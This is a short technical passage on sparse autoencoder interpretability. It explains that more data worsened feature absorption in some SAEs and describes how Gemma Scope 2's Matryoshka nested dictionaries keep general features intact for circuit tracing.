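More data doesn't reliably fix absorption. When Koriagin and colleagues increased the number of distinct activations, absorption got worse for their SAEs with 32,000 and 64,000 features, even as the reconstruction error improved.

Gemma Scope 2 uses *Matryoshka* training to reduce such problems. It trains nested dictionaries of increasing size and requires each to reconstruct the activation on its own, which favors keeping general features intact in the smallest ones. Ameisen and colleagues also think circuit tracing probably needs features at several levels of detail. With nested dictionaries, a reader could start from a small set of general features and use specific ones only where the general ones leave too much unexplained.
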